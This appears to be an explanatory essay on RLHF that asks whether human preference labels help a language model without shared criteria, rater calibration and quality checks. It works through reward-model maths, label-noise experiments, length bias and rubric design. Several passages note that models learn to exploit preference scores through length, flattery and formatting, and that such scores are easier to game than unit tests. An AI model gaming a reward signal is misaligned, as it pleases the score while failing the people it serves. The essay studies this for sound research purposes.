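# Whether human feedback improves a language model without shared criteria, rater calibration and quality checks

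## What RLHF is, and what it would mean for it to be a formality

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives it grammar, facts and a range of styles, but answering a request well is a different task from continuing a web page. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to make GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, better at answering requests, and named the result InstructGPT. In their procedure, which is now standard, people write example answers for the model to imitate, and people then compare answers the model has produced. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce the kind of answer they preferred.

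### One prompt and two answers

In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert uses a prompt with no right answer, a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A has tidy rhymed couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. Poem B is looser and mentions three seconds of memory and the hope of fresh flakes or a castle. Lambert took the poems from two companies' models. In a training project, both would normally come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because comparisons help most when they cover the sort of answer that model writes.

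A rater reads two poems written for the same prompt and picks one, say poem A. The preference label records only that she chose A over B for that prompt. It does not include her reason, which may have been the rhyme, the ending, or the fact that A came first on the screen. It also doesn't show that A is a good poem, since she only compared it with B. Some projects also ask raters how strongly they prefer their choice, on a five- or eight-point scale, but usually keep only which answer they preferred. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per prompt by asking raters to rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

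Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries out, far more answers than raters can read. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in the raters' place. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links those numbers to the labels:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

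Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each poem a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring poem a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the formula. If the reward model starts with 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, the formula gives the rater's choice, A, a 40% chance, and the update raises A's score and lowers B's.

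Under this formula, disagreement among raters shrinks the gap between the two scores, but only an even split reduces it to zero. If many raters judge the same pair and 70% of them prefer the rhymed poem, its best-fitting lead is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. At 60% the lead is about 0.41, and at 50% it is zero.

By the last step the raters have gone home. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The language model writes a new goldfish poem, the reward model scores it, and the update makes high-scoring poems more likely. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and answers, is the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

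$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In this expression, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model. If a poem scores 2 and the model has become twenty times more likely to write it, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, which leaves 1.7. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones in its training data, and because without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

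Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The score in the Bradley-Terry formula is instead the language model's shift away from its starting point, $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

In this basic form, neither method has a step that distinguishes careful labels from careless ones, so any such check has to happen beforehand.

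### Where human labels stand in 2026

For mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward a model when a program confirms its answer, and human comparison has moved to the end of training. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) document a full training recipe from Amazon in which RLHF is the last of eight stages. They put it last because a preference score is easier to game than a unit test, and starting late gives the model less time to optimise against that score.

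Their RLHF stage used no new human labels. The team took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and had an open reward model score the answers. They used the dataset's labels only for a preliminary analysis. On Arena-Hard v2, a test in which another AI model compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. So a stage called RLHF raised its target scores without any person judging this model's answers in training or in that test.

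AI raters have also taken over part of the labelling. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a wider move from programs that check answers to AI judges with weighted rubrics in fields that lack a defined right answer. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI preferences performed about as well as human ones on summarisation and dialogue.

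People are still part of the process, though. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. Developers have not made public how they divide the work between human and AI raters for the newest models. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that as of 2026 no open model has come with its complete human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. The biggest projects therefore offer little evidence on whether careful labelling is worth the effort.

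### The claim

In an article on RLHF for Japanese language models, Human Science, a Japanese firm that sells data annotation, argues that the method depends on three routine tasks: sharing evaluation criteria, adjusting for variation in raters' judgement, and checking quality. Where these are insufficient, it says, "RLHF will remain a mere formality and will not achieve the expected effects". In the article's example, one rater finds an answer polite and another finds it roundabout, so the model has no direction in which to improve. Human Science similarly warns in a companion article that when criteria are vague, an improvement cycle can appear to run while quality stays the same.

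The firm offers no experiment to support this claim, such as a comparison of models trained with and without the three tasks. It also sells those tasks, and on the same page as the claim it advertises a team of 150 annotators and more than 48 million items of training data. The claim could still be true, and people who run annotation projects see failures that rarely reach a journal, but the firm's commercial interest means the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

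The illustration is weaker than it looks, because under the Bradley-Terry model, raters who split between "polite" and "roundabout" cancel each other out only if they split evenly. If six in ten favour the polite answer, training still pushes the language model towards politeness, though less strongly than if all the raters agreed. Disagreement between raters does not settle whether the developer wanted politeness.

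The claim as worded is also hard to refute. "Insufficient" has no threshold, so anyone can blame a failed project on too little checking and credit a successful one to enough checking. "Formality" could mean no effect or just less effect than the customer hoped for. A stricter, usable definition is that feedback is a formality when people collect it but the model does not move towards the intended quality.

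### How feedback can come to nothing

The labels may carry no information if raters click at random, or if half of them favor brevity and the other half favor detail, so their choices cancel out. The reward model then has no consistent preference to learn and fits only random variation in the sample.

Labels can also carry a lot of information about something other than the intended quality. Suppose raters in a hurry choose the longer goldfish poem because it looks like more work. Their labels will be consistent, and the reward model will predict them well. Scores will climb throughout training, so the project will seem to be succeeding, but the model will end up writing long poems. Lambert lists length among the biases that pass from preference data into models, along with formatting, flattery of the user, and the opening words of an answer. Written instructions can also make labels measure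 something other than the intended quality. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, then asked raters in the final evaluation to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because they cared most about those.

RLHF can also be a formality when the labels are sound but nobody uses them. Lambert describes a typical purchase in which a team spends about $500,000 on data delivered weekly over six weeks and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team without a working training pipeline doesn't see that improvement in time and keeps receiving comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

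Human Science's three conditions match these failures, though not perfectly. Shared criteria guard mainly against labels that measure the wrong thing. For example, a written rule that length earns no credit gives a hurried rater a reason to look again. Calibration guards against labels that cancel out, by bringing raters who prefer brevity and raters who prefer detail to the same reading of the rule. Quality checks catch careless work. They are also the only condition that addresses inaction, because somebody has to respond when a check has a consequence, such as a rejected batch or a rewritten instruction. But this applies only to bad labels, and an annotation firm's checks can't make a development team train on good ones.

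### Necessary or sufficient

The firm claims that the conditions are necessary and that feedback achieves nothing if they are neglected. A direct test would be to remove one condition, keep the rest of the project the same, and check whether the model still improves. If it clearly improved without calibration, for example, the claim would be false for calibration, even if calibrated raters would have achieved more with the same number of labels. Sufficiency is the separate claim that a project which meets all three conditions will improve its model. A single project that met all three without improving its model would count against it. Human Science does not quite promise sufficiency, though a customer could reasonably think it does.

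The success of a careful project settles neither question. Ouyang and colleagues screened their raters, wrote detailed instructions, trained people at the start and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But no comparison team worked without those precautions, so the result cannot show which of them mattered, or whether any did. The Amazon recipe doesn't settle the questions either. Chang and colleagues had no raters to calibrate and still saw gains, but whoever built the reward model they borrowed may have calibrated raters to build it.

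### Random error and shared error

How much raters' mistakes matter depends largely on what kind they are. Random errors are independent across raters and items, so they tend to cancel out over many ratings. If each rater independently picks the worse poem 30% of the time, a majority of three raters is wrong about 22% of the time and a majority of nine about 10%. Fitting a reward model to thousands of different pairs also averages out some of these errors, even without several raters voting on each pair. Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels can measure how much.

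Shared errors are mistakes that many raters make in the same direction. If everyone leans towards the longer poem, going from nine raters to ninety doesn't correct the error and makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistently a judgement repeats, between raters or for the same rater at another time. Validity is how well the judgement measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Random error lowers reliability. Error that raters share can ruin validity without lowering reliability, so a high agreement rate cannot rule it out. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this kind of validity problem in their own work. Their raters had not written the users' prompts and had to guess what each user wanted, so forty raters could agree completely on a wrong guess.

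All of this assumes that a label can be wrong, which is not obvious for a poem about a goldfish. A label error rate only makes sense relative to a stated reference judgement. Lambert leaves open whether disagreement between raters is noise or a sign that people want different things. He also points out that a reward model reduces tone, honesty, length and taste to one number, although people's preferences change with context and are sometimes circular (they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A). Some of what a project counts as rater error may be a real difference in taste that its criteria didn't resolve.

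Calibration can therefore introduce errors. A session that teaches every rater the same reading of "polite" will raise agreement whether the reading is right or wrong. If it is wrong, it replaces scattered mistakes, which more labels would have diluted, with a shared mistake that more labels won't dilute.

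## How much rater error the training can absorb

If raters' mistakes are random, a developer can calculate their effect. For a given pair of answers, let $p$ be the probability that a careful rater prefers the first. Suppose a random share $e$ of all labels is reversed, regardless of the pair. The first answer is then labelled as preferred if the careful judgement favours it and the label is not reversed, or if the careful judgement favours the second answer and the label is reversed.

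$$p_{\text{learned}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = 0.5 + (1-2e)(p-0.5)$$

A reward model with enough data learns this probability, because that is how often the first answer wins in the labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation for reward models and for DPO. With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.25$, the factor $1-2e$ is 0.5, so the distance from an even split halves from 0.4 to 0.2 and the reward model learns 0.7. The better answer still scores higher, but its lead under the Bradley-Terry formula drops from 2.20 to 0.85.

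The shrinkage occurs because the loss gives the most weight to pairs that the reward model ranks against the label. If poem A already leads by 3, another correct label raises its lead with a strength of about 0.05, while a reversed label lowers it with a strength of about 0.95. One wrong label therefore offsets about twenty right ones, and the lead falls until the two effects balance. Wang and colleagues simulated this with a single pair on which the true preference was certain. The learned probability settled near 0.8 with 20% of labels reversed and near 0.6 with 40% reversed.

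A smaller lead matters in the last step of RLHF, where training balances the score against a penalty for drifting from the language model's starting point. If every lead halves, the penalty counts for twice as much relative to the score, and the model moves less. The developer can compensate by halving $\beta$, the penalty's weight, without knowing which labels were wrong. This only partly works, because large leads shrink by a larger proportion than small ones. At 25% error no lead can exceed $\ln 3$, or 1.10, so an answer that every careful rater prefers gets only a slightly larger lead than one that nine in ten prefer.

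### The price in labels

Smaller margins are also harder to detect. If $n$ raters label the same pair, the share who choose the first answer varies by chance by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Random error multiplies the real margin by $1-2e$. To keep the margin as large as before relative to chance, $\sqrt{n}$ has to grow by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$, and the number of labels by

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

| Label error rate | Learned probability when $p = 0.9$ | Score lead | Labels needed, relative to no error |
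|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

This rule of thumb works best for close pairs. It understates the multiple for a clear-cut pair, which is about nine at $p = 0.9$ and 25% error, because error-free labels on such a pair hardly vary. At 50% error the formula gives 0.5 for every pair, so the labels contain no information about any of them, and above 50% the order reverses.

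The last column is the best commercial argument for controlling random error. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 15% halves the number of labels a project needs. On the half-million-dollar purchase that Lambert describes, that would save up to $250,000, minus the cost of reducing the raters' error. Cutting the rate from 10% to 5% saves only about a fifth of the labels. But Human Science claims that feedback without these controls achieves nothing, and by this arithmetic a project with 25% random error still gets the same result by paying for more labels.

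### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

The arithmetic assumes plenty of data and a reward model that fits it perfectly. Real training has neither, so researchers have deliberately corrupted labels and measured how much worse the results became.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, replaced the human rater with a model so that they would know which answer in each pair was better. For each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and dialogue, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They then produced wrong labels in three ways. The first reversed labels at random. The second made the label more random the closer the two scores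 were, as when a person hesitates between similar answers. The third added a random amount to each score before comparing them, like a rater with an imprecise sense of quality. They trained the smaller model on these labels with DPO and used the reward model to check whether the smaller model's new answers beat its old ones.

Up to an error rate of 30%, each ten-point increase in error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, a ten-point increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% error, the trained model still beat the model from before the training more than half the time on both tasks. At 50%, where the ratings were random, it won less than half the time, so the training made it somewhat worse. At a given error rate, how the errors arose made no significant difference.

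The curve is steep where the formula predicts, because the number of labels needed rises from 25 to 100 times the error-free number between error rates of 40% and 45%, while the dataset stayed the same size. Still, the experiment's design made it easier for the training to succeed. The same reward model supplied the labels and judged the result, so the only disagreement in the labels was what the researchers added, and the test measured exactly the quality that the labels recorded. The small model belongs to the T5 family, which was already old in 2024.

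Gao and colleagues also tried dropping every pair on which the large reward model was less than 80% confident. This removed over half the data, yet the win rate rose for the two kinds of error that cluster in close pairs. It didn't rise for labels reversed at random, because those are equally common in clear and close pairs. This suggests that an unsteady rater's label on a close pair can be worse than no label. Filtering this way would be harder in a real project, because Gao and colleagues used the true scores to decide which pairs were doubtful.

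In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped a growing share of the labels in four public datasets. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters and measured how often each one gave the chosen answer the higher score, on held-out pairs and on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. They report that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels were flipped. As the share of flipped labels rose, the predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5, but accuracy can hold steady when this happens because it depends only on which answer scores higher. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome fell from 0.183 with no flips to 0.086 with 30%, because reward models trained on the original labels had been overconfident and the flipped labels made them less so.

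"Unaffected" overstates the result, however. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best held-out accuracy, but random guessing on a two-way choice is already right 50% of the time. A reward model with a best accuracy of 70% would fall to about 55% if it kept 78.9% of that accuracy, losing about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The 78.9% figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback, every model kept at least 93.3%.

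Spare data explains only part of the tolerance. Shen and colleagues found that 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of the full dataset's accuracy. By the formula, a dataset four to ten times larger than necessary should withstand random error of roughly 25 to 34%. But PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with much less data to spare, tolerated error about as well as HH-RLHF did.

Wang and colleagues ran the most recent of these tests on two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-1.7B. They reversed an extra 0%, 20% or 40% of the human labels in two datasets, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries. In one set of runs, they trained a reward model, had the language model write 20 answers to each prompt, and picked the answer the reward model scored highest. In the other, they trained the language model directly with DPO. GPT-5 then compared the answers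 from each method with those of the model before preference training.

| Win rate by share of labels flipped | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dialogue, best of 20 | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen, dialogue, best of 20 | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Llama, summaries, best of 20 | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen, summaries, best of 20 | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| Llama, dialogue, DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
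| Qwen, dialogue, DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Llama, summaries, DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen, summaries, DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

In all eight rows, the second batch of flipped labels did more damage than the first, which fits the curve that Gao and colleagues found. In seven of the eight, the model or the selection still beat its starting point with 40% of labels flipped. These figures are for the ordinary training methods. Wang and colleagues' corrected loss functions recovered some of the lost performance.

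The exception is Qwen on dialogue, where choosing the best of 20 answers won only 43.9% of comparisons. An uninformed reward model would pick at random and should win about half. The figure may be lower because a reward model that has learned very little gives its top score to unusual answers, which are more often bad than good. Some of the shortfall may also be chance, since the table has no margins of error.

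### Why the thresholds differ

The experiments started from different amounts of error. Gao and colleagues' labels were perfect by construction until they spoiled them. The other two teams flipped labels in existing datasets, some from people and some from AI models, that already contained mistakes, and Wang and colleagues warn that 0% added flips does not mean 0% error. Errors on top of errors do not simply add up, because flipping a wrong label makes it right. The factors multiply instead:

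$$1-2e_{\text{total}} = (1-2e_{\text{original}})(1-2e_{\text{added}})$$

If a quarter of the dialogue labels were wrong to begin with, the three columns of the table would represent total error rates of 25%, 35% and 45%. The last column would then fall on the steepest part of Gao and colleagues' curve, and the Qwen result would be less surprising.

The teams also measured different things. Shen and colleagues tested whether a reward model could correctly rank two given answers. Choosing the best of 20 is harder, because the answer with the highest score may have been scored too high by mistake. When 45% error has cut a lead from 2.20 to 0.16, a small error in fitting the reward model is enough to put the wrong answer on top. Reinforcement learning searches even harder for high scores. A developer therefore can't assume from steady accuracy on held-out pairs that the same labels won't harm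 the final model.

The damage also depends on the model. With the same dialogue labels, Llama fell from 80.0% to 69.7% and Qwen from 63.4% to 43.9%. Qwen is the smaller of the two, but size alone doesn't explain the gap, since Qwen started ahead of Llama when choosing among summaries. No single error rate marks the point at which feedback stops working, but across the flipped-label tests, damage is mild at first and becomes severe somewhere above 30 or 40%. The models that the three teams trained on corrupted labels had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, and Gao and colleagues say nobody had yet verified whether their result carries over to other models and training methods.

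### How much error real datasets contain

Whether that tolerance is enough depends on how many labels are wrong in practice. The usual estimate is 20 to 40%, which Wang and colleagues give as the normal range for real preference datasets. They cite Gao and colleagues, who had collected it from earlier work. Only one entry in that collection, from Zheng and colleagues in 2023, is about human raters. It puts crowd workers' error at 19 to 37% on a set of conversational questions called MT-Bench. The other entries concern AI raters and reward models, and most of them presumably count disagreement with the human label as error. A reward model that predicts 65% of human choices would then be listed with 35% noise, even if the humans were right every time. The range is therefore much weaker evidence of how often people mislabel pairs than its repetition suggests.

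Even for the human entry, the figure measures disagreement with a reference such as an expert's choice, and experts make mistakes too. If the worker and the expert err independently at the same rate $e$, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of pairs, so a disagreement of 19 to 37% corresponds to an error rate of 11 to 25% each. On matters of taste, like the two goldfish poems, they may disagree without either being wrong. Disagreement can also understate the worker's error rate, because a worker and an expert who share a bias can both be wrong on a pair where they agree.

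In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated label noise in five public datasets using Cleanlab, a software library that flags items whose label conflicts with a trained model's prediction. It flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF and 47.77% of SHP, a dataset built from Reddit users' preferences, but 3.58% of HelpSteer, 6.09% of UltraFeedback and 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF.

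Pan and colleagues rightly describe the flagged items as potentially noisy. The two high figures are doubtful because the model seems to have had to guess whether each answer had won without seeing its rival. Their method scores answers one at a time, and they count 321,600 items in HH-RLHF, about twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues list for it. Often the answer alone can't settle whether it won. A decent goldfish poem wins against a dull one and loses to a brilliant one, and both labels are correct. Random guesses would conflict with about half the labels, and 47.77% is close to that. The three datasets with low figures have scores for individual answers, which suit the method much better.

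The experiments give another reason to doubt that 39% of HH-RLHF is randomly wrong. If it were, flipping a further 40% would bring the share of wrong labels to nearly 48%, and training would need about 500 times as many labels as it would if none were wrong. Yet Llama trained on those labels with DPO won 69.8% of comparisons, while Gao and colleagues' model won only somewhat more than half with 45% of labels wrong. The comparison is loose because the models and judges differ, but it suggests a lower rate of random error than the flags do.

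HH-RLHF may still be noisier than other datasets. Shen and colleagues found that as they flipped more labels, the predictions of reward models trained on it, and on a dataset of votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena, moved towards 0.5 faster than those of models trained on the other datasets. They took this as a sign of more error in the original HH-RLHF labels. They also found that the answers in its pairs are much more similar than those in UltraFeedback's, and similar answers produce near-even preferences even when no rater makes a mistake. The labels alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If careful raters would split 90 to 10 on a pair and 25% of the labels are reversed, 70% of the labels favour the better answer. The result is the same if careful raters would split 70 to 30 and no labels are reversed. Distinguishing the two cases requires other information, such as an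 agreed reference answer or the same rater's second judgement.

### When the errors point the same way

All the deliberate errors described so far were unbiased. For example, Gao and colleagues' imprecise rater was as likely to overrate the short answer as the long one. Such errors weaken the right pattern in the labels without adding a wrong one. Hurried raters who favour longer answers do add a wrong pattern, and the overall error rate does not reveal it.

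Suppose that one answer in each pair is clearly better, and that in three quarters of the pairs it is also the longer one. Raters choose the wrong answer in 10% of those pairs, and in 70% of the pairs where the better answer is shorter. Overall, 25% of labels are wrong, the same share as in the example at the start. A reward model that can detect both quality and length fits these labels best by giving an answer a lead of about 0.7 for being better and about 1.5 for being longer. With 25% random error, it would have given 1.1 for being better and nothing for length. In the biased project, the language model therefore gets more reward for padding its poem than for improving it.

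Testing the reward model on fresh labels from the same raters would make it look more accurate than it is. It would match 85% of their labels by always choosing the longer answer. The reward model trained on random errors would match at most 75% of its own raters' labels, even though it ranks every pair correctly.

Pan and colleagues tested a mild form of directional error. They marked single answers as good or bad, then flipped good marks to bad at a different rate than bad marks to good. With rates of 10% and 20%, in either order, their noise-resistant reward model did about as well as it did with equal rates in that range. This is reassuring about raters who are uniformly harsh or lenient, because uniform harshness lowers every answer's chance of a good mark without changing how the answers rank. The test doesn't cover length bias, where the error depends on what the answer looks like.

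The mathematics has the same limit. Wang and colleagues show that their correction still works when error rates differ between pairs, but only if the rate stays below half on every pair. In the example, the error rate is 70% on pairs where the shorter answer is better, which breaks that condition even though the average is only 25%. Automatic cleaning can make matters worse. Pan and colleagues' method relies on good labels fitting the general pattern better than bad ones do, and they acknowledge that errors resembling a systematic pattern could defeat it. On the pairs where the shorter answer is better, the 30% of labels that are correct are the ones that don't fit the pattern, so a filter for misfits would remove them first.

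## Writing evaluation criteria that raters apply in the same way

A shared bias, such as hurried raters' preference for longer responses, is easiest to prevent when the criteria are being written, before raters label any responses.

Raters also misunderstand what the developer wants. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, lists the remedies earlier projects tried: working with raters in person, long written guidelines, and a chat where raters can ask questions. But the confusion can start with the people who write the guidelines. The paper cites a 2019 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, in which freelance raters chose among four texts and agreed with the researchers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries. Guessing would have given 25%. The researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the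 time on a small subset of the tasks, so the freelancers could hardly have learned a shared standard from them.

### From "polite" to a usable rule

In Human Science's example, one rater finds an answer polite and another finds it roundabout. This could happen if a customer asks a shop's email assistant to change a delivery date after her parcel has left the warehouse. Answer A thanks her for writing, apologises for the inconvenience, assures her that the shop has considered her request carefully, and mentions in its fourth sentence that a change may be difficult. Answer B reads: "I'm sorry, we can't change the date once a parcel has left. If you refuse the delivery, we'll refund you." If the only criterion is that the more polite answer wins, one rater may pick A while another finds A evasive and picks B, and both will have followed the rule.

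The first step is to split "polite" into the two qualities it combined, courtesy and directness. Each quality then needs a definition and examples of borderline answers, since raters don't need help with clear cases. The shop might decide that an answer fails on courtesy if it blames or belittles the customer, but not just because it is brief. An answer is direct if the decision appears in the first two sentences. One sentence of thanks or apology is acceptable, but a second counts against the answer. The phrase "may be difficult" does not count as a refusal.

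The criteria also need an order of priority for when the qualities conflict. In Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample from a company that supplies raters to AI developers, raters rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and explain any trade-off they made. Read literally, that order lets a slightly more helpful answer beat a much safer one. Mercor also defines accuracy as including all relevant information, which gives a rater a reason to call the longer answer more accurate. A minimum standard avoids the problem with strict ranking. In the shop's case, an answer that fails on courtesy loses, and if both answers pass, the more direct one is preferred, which lets both raters see why B wins.

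Some pairs should get no winner. If two answers are equally courteous and direct, a rater who has to choose will fall back on something outside the criteria, such as length or position on the screen, and her label will be indistinguishable from a considered one. A tie option prevents this. A separate "cannot judge" option is for raters who lack the necessary information, such as whether the shop refunds refused parcels. Leaving pairs without a winner out of training may do little harm, since Gao and colleagues got better results after dropping close pairs when the errors were concentrated in those pairs.

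A pilot then tests whether the rule works. Two raters per pair are too few, because they will agree half the time even on a pair that divides people evenly. Four raters split two against two on such a pair 38% of the time, but only 5% of the time on a clear pair where each rater makes a mistake 10% of the time. An even split is therefore a good reason to reread the rule, while a single dissenter often means only that one rater made a mistake. The criteria's author should also read some of the unanimous pairs, in case all the raters made the same mistake.

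In the shop's pilot, a customer might write that the parcel was a gift for a relative who has just died, and half the raters might find B's opening cold. The shop would then add an exception that allows two sentences of sympathy when a customer reports a death. It would test the new version on fresh pairs, because the raters have already discussed the old ones.

Each label should include the version of the criteria that the rater used. Suppose that 80% of raters chose A under the original wording and 20% do under the revised wording. If the developer mixes equal numbers of both sets without recording their versions, the labels cancel out and favor neither A nor B, even though every rater followed her instructions. If the developer knows which version each label came from, it can train on the newer labels alone, and B's lead is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39.

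### Choosing a rating format

The shop could ask for the same judgement in several formats. A choice between answers A and B produces the data the reward model trains on, and it avoids numerical scores, which Kaufmann and colleagues note people find hard to give consistently. But it doesn't show whether the preferred answer is good.

Separate ratings, say from 1 to 5, do show it. They also remove the influence of screen position, because the rater sees one answer at a time. But one rater's 4 may be another's 3, and two decent answers often get the same number, which leaves no preference to train on.

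Scoring each attribute separately helps most when raters disagree. If two raters prefer different answers but both mark A as more courteous and B as more direct, they differ only over which quality matters more, which the shop should decide. A single overall choice would have hidden this. Separate scores take more time per item, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. Ouyang and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement for InstructGPT, with an overall score from 1 to 7 and yes/no questions on matters such as toxicity.

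Checklists of yes/no questions further reduce the room for personal taste. Raters should agree, for example, on whether a refusal appears in the first two sentences. But a checklist covers only what its author thought of, and two answers with the same ticks tie even if one is much better. Checklists therefore suit requirements that a rater can look up in the text, but would be a poor way to choose between two poems on the same subject.

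Developers commonly assume that pairwise choices are more reliable than ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from HH-RLHF, half from its helpfulness part and half from its harmlessness part. The raters were 33 computer science graduate students with an hour of training. Two students judged each item in both formats, at different times and in a different order. In one format, they rated single answers from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose A, B or neither, and said whether the better answer was a little or much better. Dsouza and Kovatchev then derived a preference from each pair of ratings to compare the two formats.

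| | Two raters, pairwise choice | Two raters, preference from ratings | Same rater, across the two formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same judgement | 59% | 54% | 60% |
| Only one of the two judgements is "neither" | 22% | 32% | 28% |
| Opposite choices | 19% | 14% | 12% |
| Agreement beyond chance (0 = none, 1 = perfect) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Pairwise choice had no clear advantage over ratings. It produced more identical judgements but also more direct contradictions. With ratings, there were more cases in which one rater saw a difference and the other did not. The ratings also helped check whether raters favoured whichever answer came first. In the pairwise format, raters chose the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%, but the first answers also got higher ratings when raters saw them alone, so Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that they were simply better.

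The last column of the table shows that a student who switched formats gave the same judgement only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students did within the pairwise format. The items that caused the sharpest disagreements also mostly differed between formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves and that disagreement depends mainly on the format and the choice of raters. The experiment can't fully support that conclusion. No student judged the same items twice in the same format, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency from one day to another.

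They also tried eight language models as raters, with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters. In each pair of answers, they took a model's preference to be the one it could better predict from the conversation. The models they compared with each other agreed strongly, at 0.75 or more on the same chance-corrected scale, but the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The items that divided the models were also almost entirely different from those that divided the students. When asked directly for ratings, the models matched the human labels even less well. These models are small by current standards, and agreement with people rose with size, but they are a clear case of raters who agree closely with each other while measuring something other than what people measure.

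Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately asked raters to judge "quality" without defining it, so their study doesn't measure how well explicit criteria work, only how raters behave without them. In the pairwise format, raters contradicted each other outright on about one pair in five, which is far from the random clicking that would make feedback worthless. Dsouza and Kovatchev also report that agreement rose from 0.43 to 0.72 when they dropped the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements, and they call the remaining data high-quality. This reasoning is partly circular, because removing the largest disagreements is bound to raise agreement.

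### Searching for the rules that divide graders

A manual pilot covers a few dozen cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) automated the search for unclear rules. The team, which included researchers from the AI companies Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, tested OpenAI's model specification, a long public document on how its models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that claims, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

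Twelve models answered each request. An AI model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly the answer favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured how much the answers differed. They differed widely on more than 70,000 of 300,000 requests.

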